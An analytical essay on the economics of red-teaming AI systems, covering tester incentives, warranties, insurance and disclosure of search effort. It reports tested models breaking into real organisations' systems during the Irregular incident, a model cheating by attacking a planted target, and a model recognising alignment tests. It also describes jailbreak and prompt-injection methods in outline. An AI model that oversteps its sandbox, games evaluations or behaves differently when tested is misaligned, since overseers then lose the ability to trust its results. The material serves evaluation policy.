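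It is also unclear whether clients pay more for a well-known auditor. Simunic and Stein describe a study of 397 American audits in which the eight largest firms charged no more than others, and a study of 136 Australian companies in which those firms charged significantly more. The effect is hard to measure partly because an audit fee, like a red-teaming fee, depends on both the price per unit of work and the amount of work.

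### What happened after a tester's mistake became public

Irregular's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how laboratories treat a tester that makes a serious mistake. Irregular told models they were working in a closed environment, but a configuration error had given them internet access, and some of them broke into real organisations' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this one problem caused the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to Globes, OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless said in August that they were still working with Irregular.

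The laboratories may have been right to keep using Irregular. It failed to contain the test, which is different from searching shallowly, and it says it has fixed the problem. Dropping a capable tester over an honest mistake could leave a laboratory with worse testing. But the laboratories may also have had few alternatives. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, relaying a CNBC report, quotes an AI executive who considers Irregular one of the few organisations able to do such work. The others named are METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research.

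A tester that buyers can't easily replace loses less if it is caught skimping. Suppose it then has only a 50% chance of losing the client. The premium needed to keep it thorough doubles, and in the yearly example the lowest workable detection probability rises from 14% to 28%. A shortage of testers also has an advantage, because a laboratory has as much difficulty punishing a strict tester as a lazy one. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* raises the possibility that concentration improves company audits, because a client has fewer lenient auditors to switch to.

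There seems to be no public case of a laboratory dropping a tester because its search was too shallow. That could mean that frontier testers work hard, that laboratories part with them quietly, or that nobody notices shallow testing. There is clearer evidence of relationships continuing or growing. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). By November it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI described this as deepening years of work with outside evaluators, and it plans longer engagements later. For a nonprofit such as METR, the risk of losing future access to models may matter more than the risk of losing future profit.

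A tester's access to models can also depend on factors unrelated to the quality of its work. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the US government had asked American laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and then dropped the request. A tester that could lose its next job for political reasons has less to gain from protecting its reputation.

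### What the reputation is for

Repeat business rewards what a buyer can observe. A laboratory can easily tell whether a tester finished before the release date, kept its secrets and was pleasant to deal with. Suppose that leaking a secret and searching shallowly would each earn the tester $100,000, and that the laboratory would detect a leak 90% of the time but a shallow search only 5% of the time. With yearly jobs, a premium of about $12,300 would be enough to prevent the leak, while preventing the shallow search would take about $222,000. A $50,000 premium would therefore prevent the leak but not the shallow search. Some buyers may also value a lenient tester, in which case repeat business would reward leniency directly.

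The laboratories value discretion. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Irregular's conduct fits this preference. In early August it declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's incident became public in September, although Irregular says it had told the developers concerned in late July. A laboratory might reasonably see that silence as good service, but an insurer or regulator would have wanted to know sooner.

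Publication can bring the two kinds of reputation closer together. If testers publish their methods and findings, other buyers and specialists can judge how well they search, and testers can win work by finding flaws. OpenAI says its new agreements will lead to public reports. The effect of those reports on a tester's reputation for searching well will depend partly on who decides what goes into them.

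## The view that testers should bear the cost of what they miss

The retailer with the refund agent may not order another test for years, so reputation gives it little protection. A tester that had to pay for the flaws it missed would have a reason to search thoroughly even on a one-off job. Economists who study credence goods call this liability, a rule or contract that makes the seller provide sufficient quality or pay for the failure.

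The tester can accept the cost voluntarily by offering a warranty that pays the buyer if a missed flaw causes a loss. A contract or a court can also impose that cost. Or an insurer can take on the risk and charge a higher premium when the testing was weak.

### How large a warranty has to be

Suppose a thorough search leaves a serious flaw in 10% of systems and a shallow one in 50%. Half of the remaining flaws later cause a loss that the buyer can trace to the tester. These figures are invented, like the others in the worked examples below. If the tester promises to pay W for each such flaw, it expects to pay 0.1 × 0.5 × W = 0.05W after a thorough search and 0.5 × 0.5 × W = 0.25W after a shallow one. Skimping saves it $100,000, so thorough work is the better choice when

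0.25W − 0.05W ≥ $100,000, or W ≥ $500,000

If the buyer can trace only a tenth of the remaining flaws, the difference shrinks to 0.04W and the payout must reach $2.5 million. The payout must also be larger if the shallow search is slightly better, because skimping then adds less to the tester's expected payout. If the shallow search left a flaw in 40% of systems rather than 50%, the tester would need to promise about $667,000 with half the flaws traced.

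With a $500,000 warranty, a thorough tester expects to pay out $25,000 per job and so needs to charge at least $145,000. The expected payout is the same with the $2.5 million warranty, because each payout is five times as large and a fifth as likely. Poor tracing therefore leaves the average cost of a thorough tester's warranty unchanged but concentrates it in rare payouts that could bankrupt a small firm. The buyer gets the $25,000 back on average as compensation, but it never gets back the premium it pays to keep a tester's reputation valuable.

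A warranty can also help buyers recognise good testers. If the payout is $600,000, then including expected claims, a thorough job costs the tester $150,000 and a shallow one $170,000. At a price of $160,000, only a thorough tester makes money. Woods and Moore contrast this with certification in *Cyber warranties*, since certification costs a seller about the same regardless of how well its product works.

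### The warranties that security firms have sold

WhiteHat Security (2014), which tested websites for flaws, promised a full refund if a customer suffered a breach through a vulnerability that it "should have discovered but missed". According to eWeek's *WhiteHat Is Guaranteeing Security*, the company also offered to pay up to $250,000 of the customer's breach costs, and raised the limit to $500,000 in 2015. No customer had made a claim by then.

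Few other testers followed WhiteHat in offering a warranty. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) listed 14 security vendors that had publicly announced warranties since 2014, but only WhiteHat and AsTech offered them on security audits. Most of the rest sold software that protects computers or backs up data. No AI red-teaming firm seems to publicly offer a warranty that pays for flaws it missed.

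AsTech's warranty had a limit of $5 million, well above what the worked example requires, but it covered only losses from vulnerabilities that were publicly known at the time of the audit. Woods and Moore found that the contract defined these using a public database and a list of 122 known vulnerabilities. They thought the exclusion was reasonable because it protected the firm from paying for flaws nobody had yet discovered. But a similar warranty for the retailer would cover published jailbreaks and exclude a new way of tricking the refund tool, so the tester would have a strong incentive to check for known attacks but no incentive to look for new ones.

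The other terms were also narrow. Of the 15 warranties Woods and Moore examined, ten promised only to repair or replace the product. The other five covered some of the costs of an attack, but none covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties. One monitoring firm paid only for attacks by "advanced persistent threats", sophisticated groups that are presumably harder to detect than ordinary criminals. Buyers can learn from such exclusions which failures a seller is unwilling to cover. Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market but did stop sellers from exaggerating what their products could do.

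Claims records are weak evidence of whether warranties improve quality. Coalition, an insurer with a competing product, reports that CrowdStrike had paid no claims in the four years after announcing its warranty, and treats this as proof that such warranties are largely marketing. The lack of claims could also mean that the product worked. A red-team report without findings is ambiguous in the same way.

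Woods, who then worked for Coalition, found some evidence that better vendors offer warranties. He compared 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers. Products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars and the others 4.46. The difference was statistically significant, but only five products had warranties, and he acknowledged that ratings also reflect things like customer service. If customers can't tell how well a product stops attacks, their ratings can't measure it.

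### What contracts and courts can add

Most buyers get much less than a warranty. Grossman (2016), who founded WhiteHat, complained in *An Insiders Guide To Cyber Insurance And Security Guarantees* that the industry sold everything "as is". Wordfence, a website security service, offers slightly more generous terms. It promises "reasonable care", but if it falls short, it need only correct the work or refund the fee, whichever it prefers.

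In the example, a refund is too small to deter skimping. If the fee is $200,000 and the buyer can trace half of the remaining flaws, a shallow search saves the tester $100,000 and raises its expected refunds by only $40,000. Damages capped at the fee also fail to deter skimping.

A promise of reasonable care also differs from a warranty in what the buyer has to prove. A warranty makes the tester pay for any flaw it missed within the agreed terms, while a duty of care, whether it comes from the contract or from negligence law, makes the tester pay only if it searched carelessly. If courts could always tell whether a search was careless, a thorough tester would pay nothing and a shallow one would expect to pay 0.25W, so damages of $400,000 would deter skimping. But the court would need to know how the tester searched, which the buyer couldn't observe, and would need a standard to judge the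 search against. Woods concluded from the warranties that no single definition of reasonable care fits all security products.

The law currently puts more of the risk on the buyer than on the tester. According to *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm CMS, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim for injury or property damage from the maker of a defective AI product, including a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. CMS warns that claimants could also pursue outside parties involved in the red teaming, but cites no case where this has happened.

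This gives the buyer a reason to want thorough testing but to avoid a record of it. If red teaming showed the buyer that its product could do harm, a claimant could use that as evidence that the product was defective. CMS says that legal privilege might protect the reports from disclosure, but that this is not guaranteed. Detailed logs would help the buyer prove that its tester was careless, but they would also help an injured customer sue the buyer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have less choice about keeping records, because the EU AI Act requires them to document their adversarial testing.

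### Collecting on the promise

Even with a generous warranty, the buyer must show that the flaw was in scope and present in the version the tester examined. Scope is fairly easy to define for a website. Synopsys's terms for a version of WhiteHat's Sentinel service require the customer to list the hostnames it wants tested and to buy another subscription if it changes them. Scope is harder to define for an AI agent, because the retailer may rewrite the agent's instructions every week and the company that supplies the underlying model may update it without asking. One warranty that Woods and Moore read required a new security analysis whenever the buyer modified the software, which would be expensive for an agent that changes this often.

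Even if nothing has changed, a later failure doesn't prove the search was careless. If an attack works on 2% of attempts, 13% of testers who try it 100 times will never see it succeed. Woods adds that breaches often involve several steps and several companies' software, and that investigators don't consistently identify a single cause. If disputes like these defeat half the claims that would otherwise succeed, the $500,000 payout has to rise to $1 million.

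Warranties also create moral hazard for the buyer. A retailer with $500,000 of protection has less reason to monitor its agent or limit the refunds it can issue. If poor tracing pushes the payout to $2.5 million and a breach costs only $1 million, the retailer would profit from a breach it could trace. Sellers respond by attaching conditions. Most of the conditions Woods and Moore found were vague, such as a duty to maintain the product properly, which leaves the buyer unsure what would void the warranty. One seller required customers to give up the ability to change the product at all. That would prevent careless changes, but a retailer could hardly run customer service under that restriction.

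A small tester may be unable to pay. With assets of $300,000, it can lose no more than that, whatever the contract says. Skimping then adds at most $60,000 to its expected bill, so it still gains $40,000. Large security companies can make more credible promises, but many also sell AI defences and so have an interest in what the tests find. An insurer can cover a smaller firm's promise, as some insurers did for the warranties in Woods and Moore's sample. Grossman reported that one vendor needed three months to set up its guarantee with an underwriter. But if the insurer charges thorough and shallow testers the same premium and pays all their claims, skimping becomes profitable again.

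Unlimited liability would not work, because no sensible firm would accept it. Even a thorough search misses some flaws, and one of them might cause a $50 million loss. In the example, a tester liable for the whole amount would expect to pay $2.5 million on a job that costs $120,000 to do. Liability must therefore be capped, but the cap can be far below the possible harm and still keep the tester honest. A $500,000 cap is enough when buyers can trace half of the missed flaws, though someone else must then bear the remaining $49.5 million.

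### How an insurer could judge testers

The buyer's insurer may be able to judge testers better than the buyer or a court can, because it sees the results of many engagements. Suppose one tester has examined 40 of the insurer's clients, and half of the flaws the tester missed lead to claims. The insurer should expect about two claims if the tester is thorough and ten if it is shallow. It doesn't have to prove that the tester missed any particular flaw, so it can avoid many of the arguments over scope and versions. With too few claims, though, the insurer could easily confuse a thorough tester with a shallow one. If only a tenth of missed flaws lead to claims, it should expect 0.4 claims from the thorough tester's clients and two from the shallow tester's.

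The insurer can pass on what it learns through its prices. If the average loss is $500,000 and half of missed flaws lead to claims, thorough testing reduces a client's expected claims from $125,000 to $25,000. The insurer could then offer a $100,000 discount for thorough testing, enough to cover the extra cost of the more thorough search. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives a precedent from commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to make improvements such as new roofs. But an insurer can inspect a roof more easily than a search for flaws. The paper also lists difficulties specific to AI, including the opacity of many systems and unsettled law on who must pay for harm.

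Insurers also have little experience of AI losses. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, red-team results can help them set prices where data on past losses is limited or missing. But an insurer must then rely on test results before it has the claims history to know whether the tests were any good. Until then, its main advantages over other users of the report are that its own money is at risk and that it can demand access to the tests before agreeing to cover the system.

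### AIUC and its standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the clearest attempt to combine testing with insurance. Its founders are Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR. It has raised about €47 million, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. In a Fortune interview (2025), Kvist compared AIUC's plan with the crash tests that car insurers helped establish, and pointed out that Toyota doesn't run those tests itself.

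AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements. To get a certificate, a company must pass an annual audit of its controls, and AIUC tests the agent again every quarter. According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. That is much more access than a tester gets through a public chat window.

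ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says it was the first company to obtain insurance backed by the standard. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the results gave insurers a basis for deciding whether to cover them. That is a good deal of testing, but the number of tests doesn't measure how much of the system they covered. ElevenLabs also says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer finished the process in four weeks. Reusing common safeguards is sensible, but the risks of the retailer's agent depend largely on what the retailer has connected to it.

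AIUC's business model also creates conflicts of interest. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the company seeking a certificate chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to use. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly.

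Bearing losses would make AIUC different from a credit-rating agency, if its share of them is large enough. In the ElevenLabs announcement, Kvist describes "leading insurers" as the ones offering the cover. A company that arranges insurance for others can earn money on each sale while someone else pays most of the claims. The strength of the founders' reply therefore depends on how much of the claims AIUC pays. Money from sales also comes in well before claims do.

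### Insurers that use a checklist, or exclude AI

Thoroughly checking the testers' work isn't always worth an insurer's money. If a policy pays at most $100,000 and a tenth of missed flaws lead to claims for that amount, thorough testing is worth $4,000 more to the insurer than shallow testing, which is too little to pay an expert to examine the search. Asking a few questions about company policies costs almost nothing. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests four for insurers to ask, about accountability for AI systems, access controls, written policies and employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. The answers are useful, but they wouldn't show how hard anyone had tried to break the system.

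Competition for customers also discourages insurers from inspecting each client's testing. Testudo, a British company that sells AI insurance through the Lloyd's market, promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It planned to cover companies that use AI from outside suppliers and turn away those that develop or customise it, which let it select customers by type instead of testing each system. Insurers also worry that many clients could fail at once because they use the same model. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* warns that one failure could lead to thousands of claims. An insurer can protect itself by limiting its total exposure to each model, without judging any client's red team.

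Other insurers do test the systems they cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit of the technology. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Armilla, another specialist, sells policies for risks such as hallucinations and declining model performance, according to *Armilla AI* by Lloyd's. A $50 million limit is probably adequate for a retailer but small for a frontier laboratory. Testudo's chief executive said that the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and that no such cover exists.

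Most insurers have not priced AI risk. In the same report, the broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither mention nor exclude it. An insurer that hasn't priced the risk has little reason to offer a discount for good testing.

Some insurers are now removing this unpriced cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

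| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Verisk's definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent, covers any trained system able to create "content or responses", which would include the retailer's agent. Testudo's co-founder predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, but a Verisk vice president said in July 2026 that he didn't know how many had (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that companies may still have cover for some AI losses under other policies, such as those for cyberattacks.

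An exclusion from the insurer Berkley matters more for testers because it applies to errors-and-omissions policies, which pay for professional mistakes. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI "by any person or entity". If a tester with this exclusion missed a flaw in a client's AI system, its policy might not cover the resulting claim. A small firm would then have little money to honor any warranty it offered.

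Exclusions also create demand for policies that cover AI explicitly. Cowbell, an American insurer, plans to sell one to small and medium-sized businesses from January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it will cover agents that exceed their authority and transactions sent to the wrong place, which are the retailer's main worries. The policy will give the retailer a reason to buy a better test only if Cowbell charges less to customers who do.

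### Paying for flaws found

Buyers could pay testers for the flaws they find instead of charging them for the flaws they miss. In the worked example, suppose half of all systems have a serious flaw. A thorough search finds it in 40% of engagements and misses it in 10%, while a shallow search finds nothing. A bonus of $250,000 for finding a serious flaw then gives the thorough tester an expected $100,000, enough to cancel the saving from doing a shallow search.

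| Payment needed to prevent skimping | Half of missed flaws traced | A tenth traced |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty for any missed flaw | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| Damages for careless search, if courts never err | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Bonus for each serious flaw found | $250,000 | $250,000 |

The bonus doesn't depend on tracing because the buyer can rerun the attack as soon as the tester reports it. The buyer could also cut the fixed fee to $20,000, since bonuses would cover the other $100,000 of a thorough tester's costs on average. But the tester would lose $100,000 each time it found nothing, and a small firm might not survive several such losses in a row.

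Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the ZEW research institute in Germany, propose a detailed version in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*. They would pay red teamers more for eliciting harmful behaviour, to direct them towards serious problems, and more for new kinds of attack, so that fewer people submit the same jailbreak. Separate validators would decide whether each output was unwanted and how severe it was. The brief criticises companies for letting red teamers assess their own success, which becomes a larger problem once their pay depends on the assessment. An independent organiser would recruit both groups and give them access to the model, and the developer would pay for the exercise.

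The proposal also changes what a buyer can learn from a clean report. Rehse and colleagues want red teaming to measure how difficult it is to produce unwanted behaviour, using the money spent or the skill required. If many skilled people compete for a large bonus and nobody earns it, that is better evidence of safety than a fixed-fee tester's report of finding nothing. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan advertises a similar approach, saying it measures how much effort it takes to make a model misbehave and runs public challenges with more than 15,000 red teamers.

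Paying testers for each flaw they find works less well as systems get safer. If only 10% of systems have a serious flaw and a thorough search finds 80% of those, the bonus must rise to $1.25 million to prevent skimping. Testers will also prefer to search where they expect to find flaws. Nobody earns a bonus for confirming that the refund tool is sound, so part of the system may go untested unless the organiser also pays for coverage.

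The ZEW brief proposes the scheme but reports no trial of it. It argues that making developers pay would encourage them to fix their models beforehand, because a safer model would earn red teamers fewer bonuses. Developers could also save money by choosing an organiser with less skilled red teamers or stricter validators. The brief says the organiser should be independent, but in its design the developer still commissions the organiser.

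## The view that testers should disclose how they searched

Warranties and bonuses reward a tester for results. A buyer could instead ask the tester to show how it searched, so that even a report with no findings would include evidence of the tester's work. If buyers could tell a 300-hour search from a 30-hour one, shallow testers could no longer charge the same price as thorough ones. The details would also help the people who use the report.

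### What each disclosure rules out

The table lists eight things a tester could disclose. If the disclosure is true, each rules out a particular kind of poor work.

| Disclosure | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled hours | An overnight automated run billed as weeks of expert work | Whether the experts were any good |
| Attempts | A handful of tries | Whether the tries differed from one another |
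| Computing | An automated search too small to find much | Whether the search had a sensible target |
| Access and safeguard settings | A test through the chat window passed off as a test with source code | Whether the tester made use of the access |
| Harms covered | A gap that nobody mentions, such as the refund tool | How hard the tester tried on each harm |
| Stopping rule | Ending the search at a convenient moment | Whether the rule demanded enough |
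| Failed attempts | One idea repeated many times | Ideas that never occurred to the tester |
| Full logs | Most exaggerated accounts of the work | Flaws that lay outside the search |

The stopping rule is the tester's reason for ending the search, such as a spent budget, a release date or 50 hours without a new finding. A list of findings leaves out failed attempts, but they are all the buyer can examine when a test finds no problems.

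### How much a run of failures proves

Failed attempts can put a limit on how often an attack works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln(0.05) is about 3 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. After 300 failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

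A 1% bound on the attack success rate gives little assurance against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a more than 99.99% chance of getting through at least once. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance of getting through is below 5%, the tester would need about 58,000 failed attempts in a row.

An automated tool can make that many attempts. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, researchers generated hundreds of thousands, covering 7,826 harmful requests. But they all came from four families of automated jailbreak, and the bound applies only to the kinds of attempt in the sample. For the retailer, 58,000 failed chat messages would not show whether an instruction hidden in a delivery note would work.

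The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a tester reaches 300 by running 30 jailbreaks ten times each, and the system nearly always responds to a given jailbreak the same way. The tester then has closer to 30 observations than 300, and the bound is nearer 10%.

A tester can also choose which attempts to report. If the true success rate is 1% and the tester runs 20 batches of 300 attempts, each batch has about a 5% chance of containing no successes, so there is a 63% chance that at least one batch contains none. The tester could report only that batch and claim the 1% bound, even though the attack probably worked about 60 times overall. A stopping rule fixed in advance and a full count of attempts would prevent this.

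OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the limits of one such zero result. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment. Attacking that target would be cheating. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not show Astra would respect limits elsewhere, because the test used only two planted services and unusually difficult exercises.

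### Reading three recent results

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier 2026 model, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to the card, experts needed six hours to develop it, so a reader can roughly estimate how much work the attack would take a skilled criminal. The card also discloses that OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

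The card gives less detail about other outside campaigns against the cyber safeguards. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns, but the passage omits the testers' names, their hours and the number of attempts. A reader can conclude that the old attacks had stopped working, but can't estimate how long a new one would take to find without knowing how hard people kept looking after the last fix. A passage on biological safeguards similarly mentions "sustained expert jailbreaking" without giving its duration.

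The Astra card has a more useful measure for a clean or nearly clean result. OpenAI reports some results by how many attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. OpenAI used a test with Gray Swan of 1,810 curated attacks to estimate that an attacker with 15 tries at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

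The 8.5% rate is still hard to extrapolate to more attempts. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed in about 45% of scenarios. If instead 8.5% of scenarios were easy to break and the rest were impossible, the rate would stay at 8.5% however many attempts the attacker made. OpenAI plots the rate at one, ten and 15 attempts, which helps a reader judge which case is closer to the truth. The attacks also came from earlier competitions, so the figure is a poor guide to what an expert could do with a week to study Astra.

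The institute's six-hour figure is easy to interpret because the search succeeded, but hours are less informative when a search fails. A weak team might spend 200 hours without finding what the institute's experts found in six, and its report would look more thorough. Testers can also pad both hours and attempts. A tester paid by the hour earns more by working slowly, and one judged by attempts can have a language model reword the same jailbreak 10,000 times overnight.

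Hours and attempts measure the effort put into a search, so they can show that it was too small but not that it was skilful. They are more useful when the tester breaks them down. "Two payment-fraud specialists spent 40 hours trying 12 kinds of attack on the refund tool" gives another expert something to criticise, while "300 hours and 50,000 prompts" does not.

Logs can contain information that totals leave out. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test and a reason to score below 50% on it, and the model still scored 99.6%. In 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment, and in some it named the type of test. This makes the score weaker evidence that the model does not deliberately hide its abilities, and someone who saw only the score would not know that.

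### What reporting standards ask for

Companies also choose different measures, which makes their reports hard to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compared Anthropic's claim to prevent 96% of prompt injections in tool use with an OpenAI score of 0.86 for handling conflicting instructions, while acknowledging that the metrics and attacks were different. Readers could not put the two companies' results on one scale, even though Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had 153 pages and OpenAI's for GPT-5 had 55.

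A shared checklist would help. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published one with 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) for chemical and biological risks. The criteria include reporting which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, how many times they ran the test and what result would have changed their conclusion. For full credit on the last point, testers must report whether they set that threshold before or after seeing the results.

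McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting the standard is not enough for red teaming, which has its own methods. The checklist has no item for how many hours a red team worked or why it stopped. It also measures only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the report describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws.

Small details of method can matter a great deal. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which applied STREAM to three reports, describes a case where an easier question format hid an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI tested two models, o1 and o3, on a set of virology questions in a format with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. When the company that created the test later asked the models to pick out every correct answer, o1 scored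 35% and o3 scored 44%.

The three reports covered o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and seven were not met by any. One of those seven was a full account of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities. Those attempts are the closest equivalent in a benchmark to a red team's search effort. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly for their detail, so the average report at the time was probably worse. All three graders had helped to write the standard, although they sent their grades to the companies for comment.

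An earlier survey looked at outside testers' reports as well. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they disclosed various features, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. The results were uneven:

| Feature | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
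| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources, including time and computing | 0.35 |
| Integrity, including how the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The reports scored lowest on the features from which a reader could learn most about effort and incentives. Independence did not seem to help. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or Britain's institute, and all seven scored zero on integrity. Four also scored zero on access and resources. These scores measure disclosure, so the testing itself may have been excellent.

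Companies' promises about future testing can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one provider a score of 10% for its commitment to outside replication of safeguard tests. The provider had promised testing by its own security teams, "supplemented by external experts", but did not describe the experts' qualifications or methods.

### Will good testers disclose voluntarily?

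Arguably, nobody needs to force testers to disclose this information. In 1981, the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman (not the founder of WhiteHat) separately showed how good sellers' disclosures could put pressure on all the others to disclose, a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose four testers' engagements are worth $200,000, $120,000, $80,000 and $40,000 to a buyer. These figures, like those in this section's other examples, are invented. If no tester discloses anything, the buyer will pay the average, $110,000. The best tester can earn more by proving its quality, so it discloses. The average for the other three is then $80,000, so the second-best tester discloses too. The average for the last two is $60,000, so the third tester also discloses. Only the worst tester stays silent, and the buyer correctly infers from its silence that its quality is low.

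In this argument, sellers can stay silent but cannot lie, disclosing costs them nothing, and buyers understand the disclosure and know that every seller could provide it. All of these assumptions are doubtful in red teaming.

Suppose disclosure costs a tester $50,000, which covers redacting its records, getting the client's permission and having lawyers check the result. The best tester still discloses, because it keeps $150,000 by disclosing and would get $110,000 by staying silent. The second-best would keep $70,000 by disclosing and gets $80,000 by staying silent with the other two, so no one else discloses. Buyers then pay the same price for work worth $120,000 and work worth $40,000.

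Unravelling also stops if buyers do not notice when a tester has disclosed nothing. If they keep paying $110,000 to any silent tester, the two worst testers have no reason to disclose. And if buyers cannot tell a good account of a search from a padded one, even the best tester gains nothing by writing a good one.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to judge a tester that doesn't disclose how it searched. The tester may have excellent records but a contract that forbids sharing them. The laboratories have sought control over what outside evaluators publish, so readers often cannot tell whether a report has a gap because the testing was incomplete or because the client wanted something left out. A client may also want the details kept private because it ordered a shallow test or fears a lawsuit.

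The low scores in the *Audit Cards* survey suggest that little unravelling had happened by early 2025. Silence about access and payment was so common that it could hardly count against any particular tester.

A buyer can partly fix this by announcing in advance how it will treat gaps in disclosure. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) offers company boards a scale for grading evidence, in which unavailable or withheld evidence is "treated as finding in itself". The retailer could tell bidders that it will count any undisclosed part of the search as untested, and an insurer could apply the same rule before giving a discount. The rule would sometimes penalise a good tester whose contract restricts disclosure, but it would also give that tester a reason to negotiate better terms with its next client.

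### Who should see the attack logs

Publishing everything would be dangerous. *Lockbox* (2026), which describes a secure system for analysing reports of network red teaming, notes that companies classify these reports as highly confidential because they contain explicit instructions for breaking in. An adversary who obtained one could easily repeat the attacks. Failed attempts are sensitive too, since an attacker could learn from them what not to try, and an attack that fails against today's model may work against another.

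In computer security, testers usually wait until a flaw is fixed before they publish it. AI has less settled rules about whom to tell. At a 2024 workshop described by Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog, the researcher Nicholas Carlini contrasted penetration testing, which has standard disclosure procedures, with his own ad hoc practice for AI. A flaw in a model also affects everyone who has built a product on that model. The retailer's tester might therefore find a flaw that only the model's supplier can fix, and publishing it would expose other shops that use the same model.

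Different readers can receive different amounts of detail. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend giving full reports to a company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. They argue that transparency alone cannot create justified trust, because many relevant details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They suggest that a few members of the audit team inspect especially sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit from greater demand for such audits, but it would still be unsafe to make the logs public.

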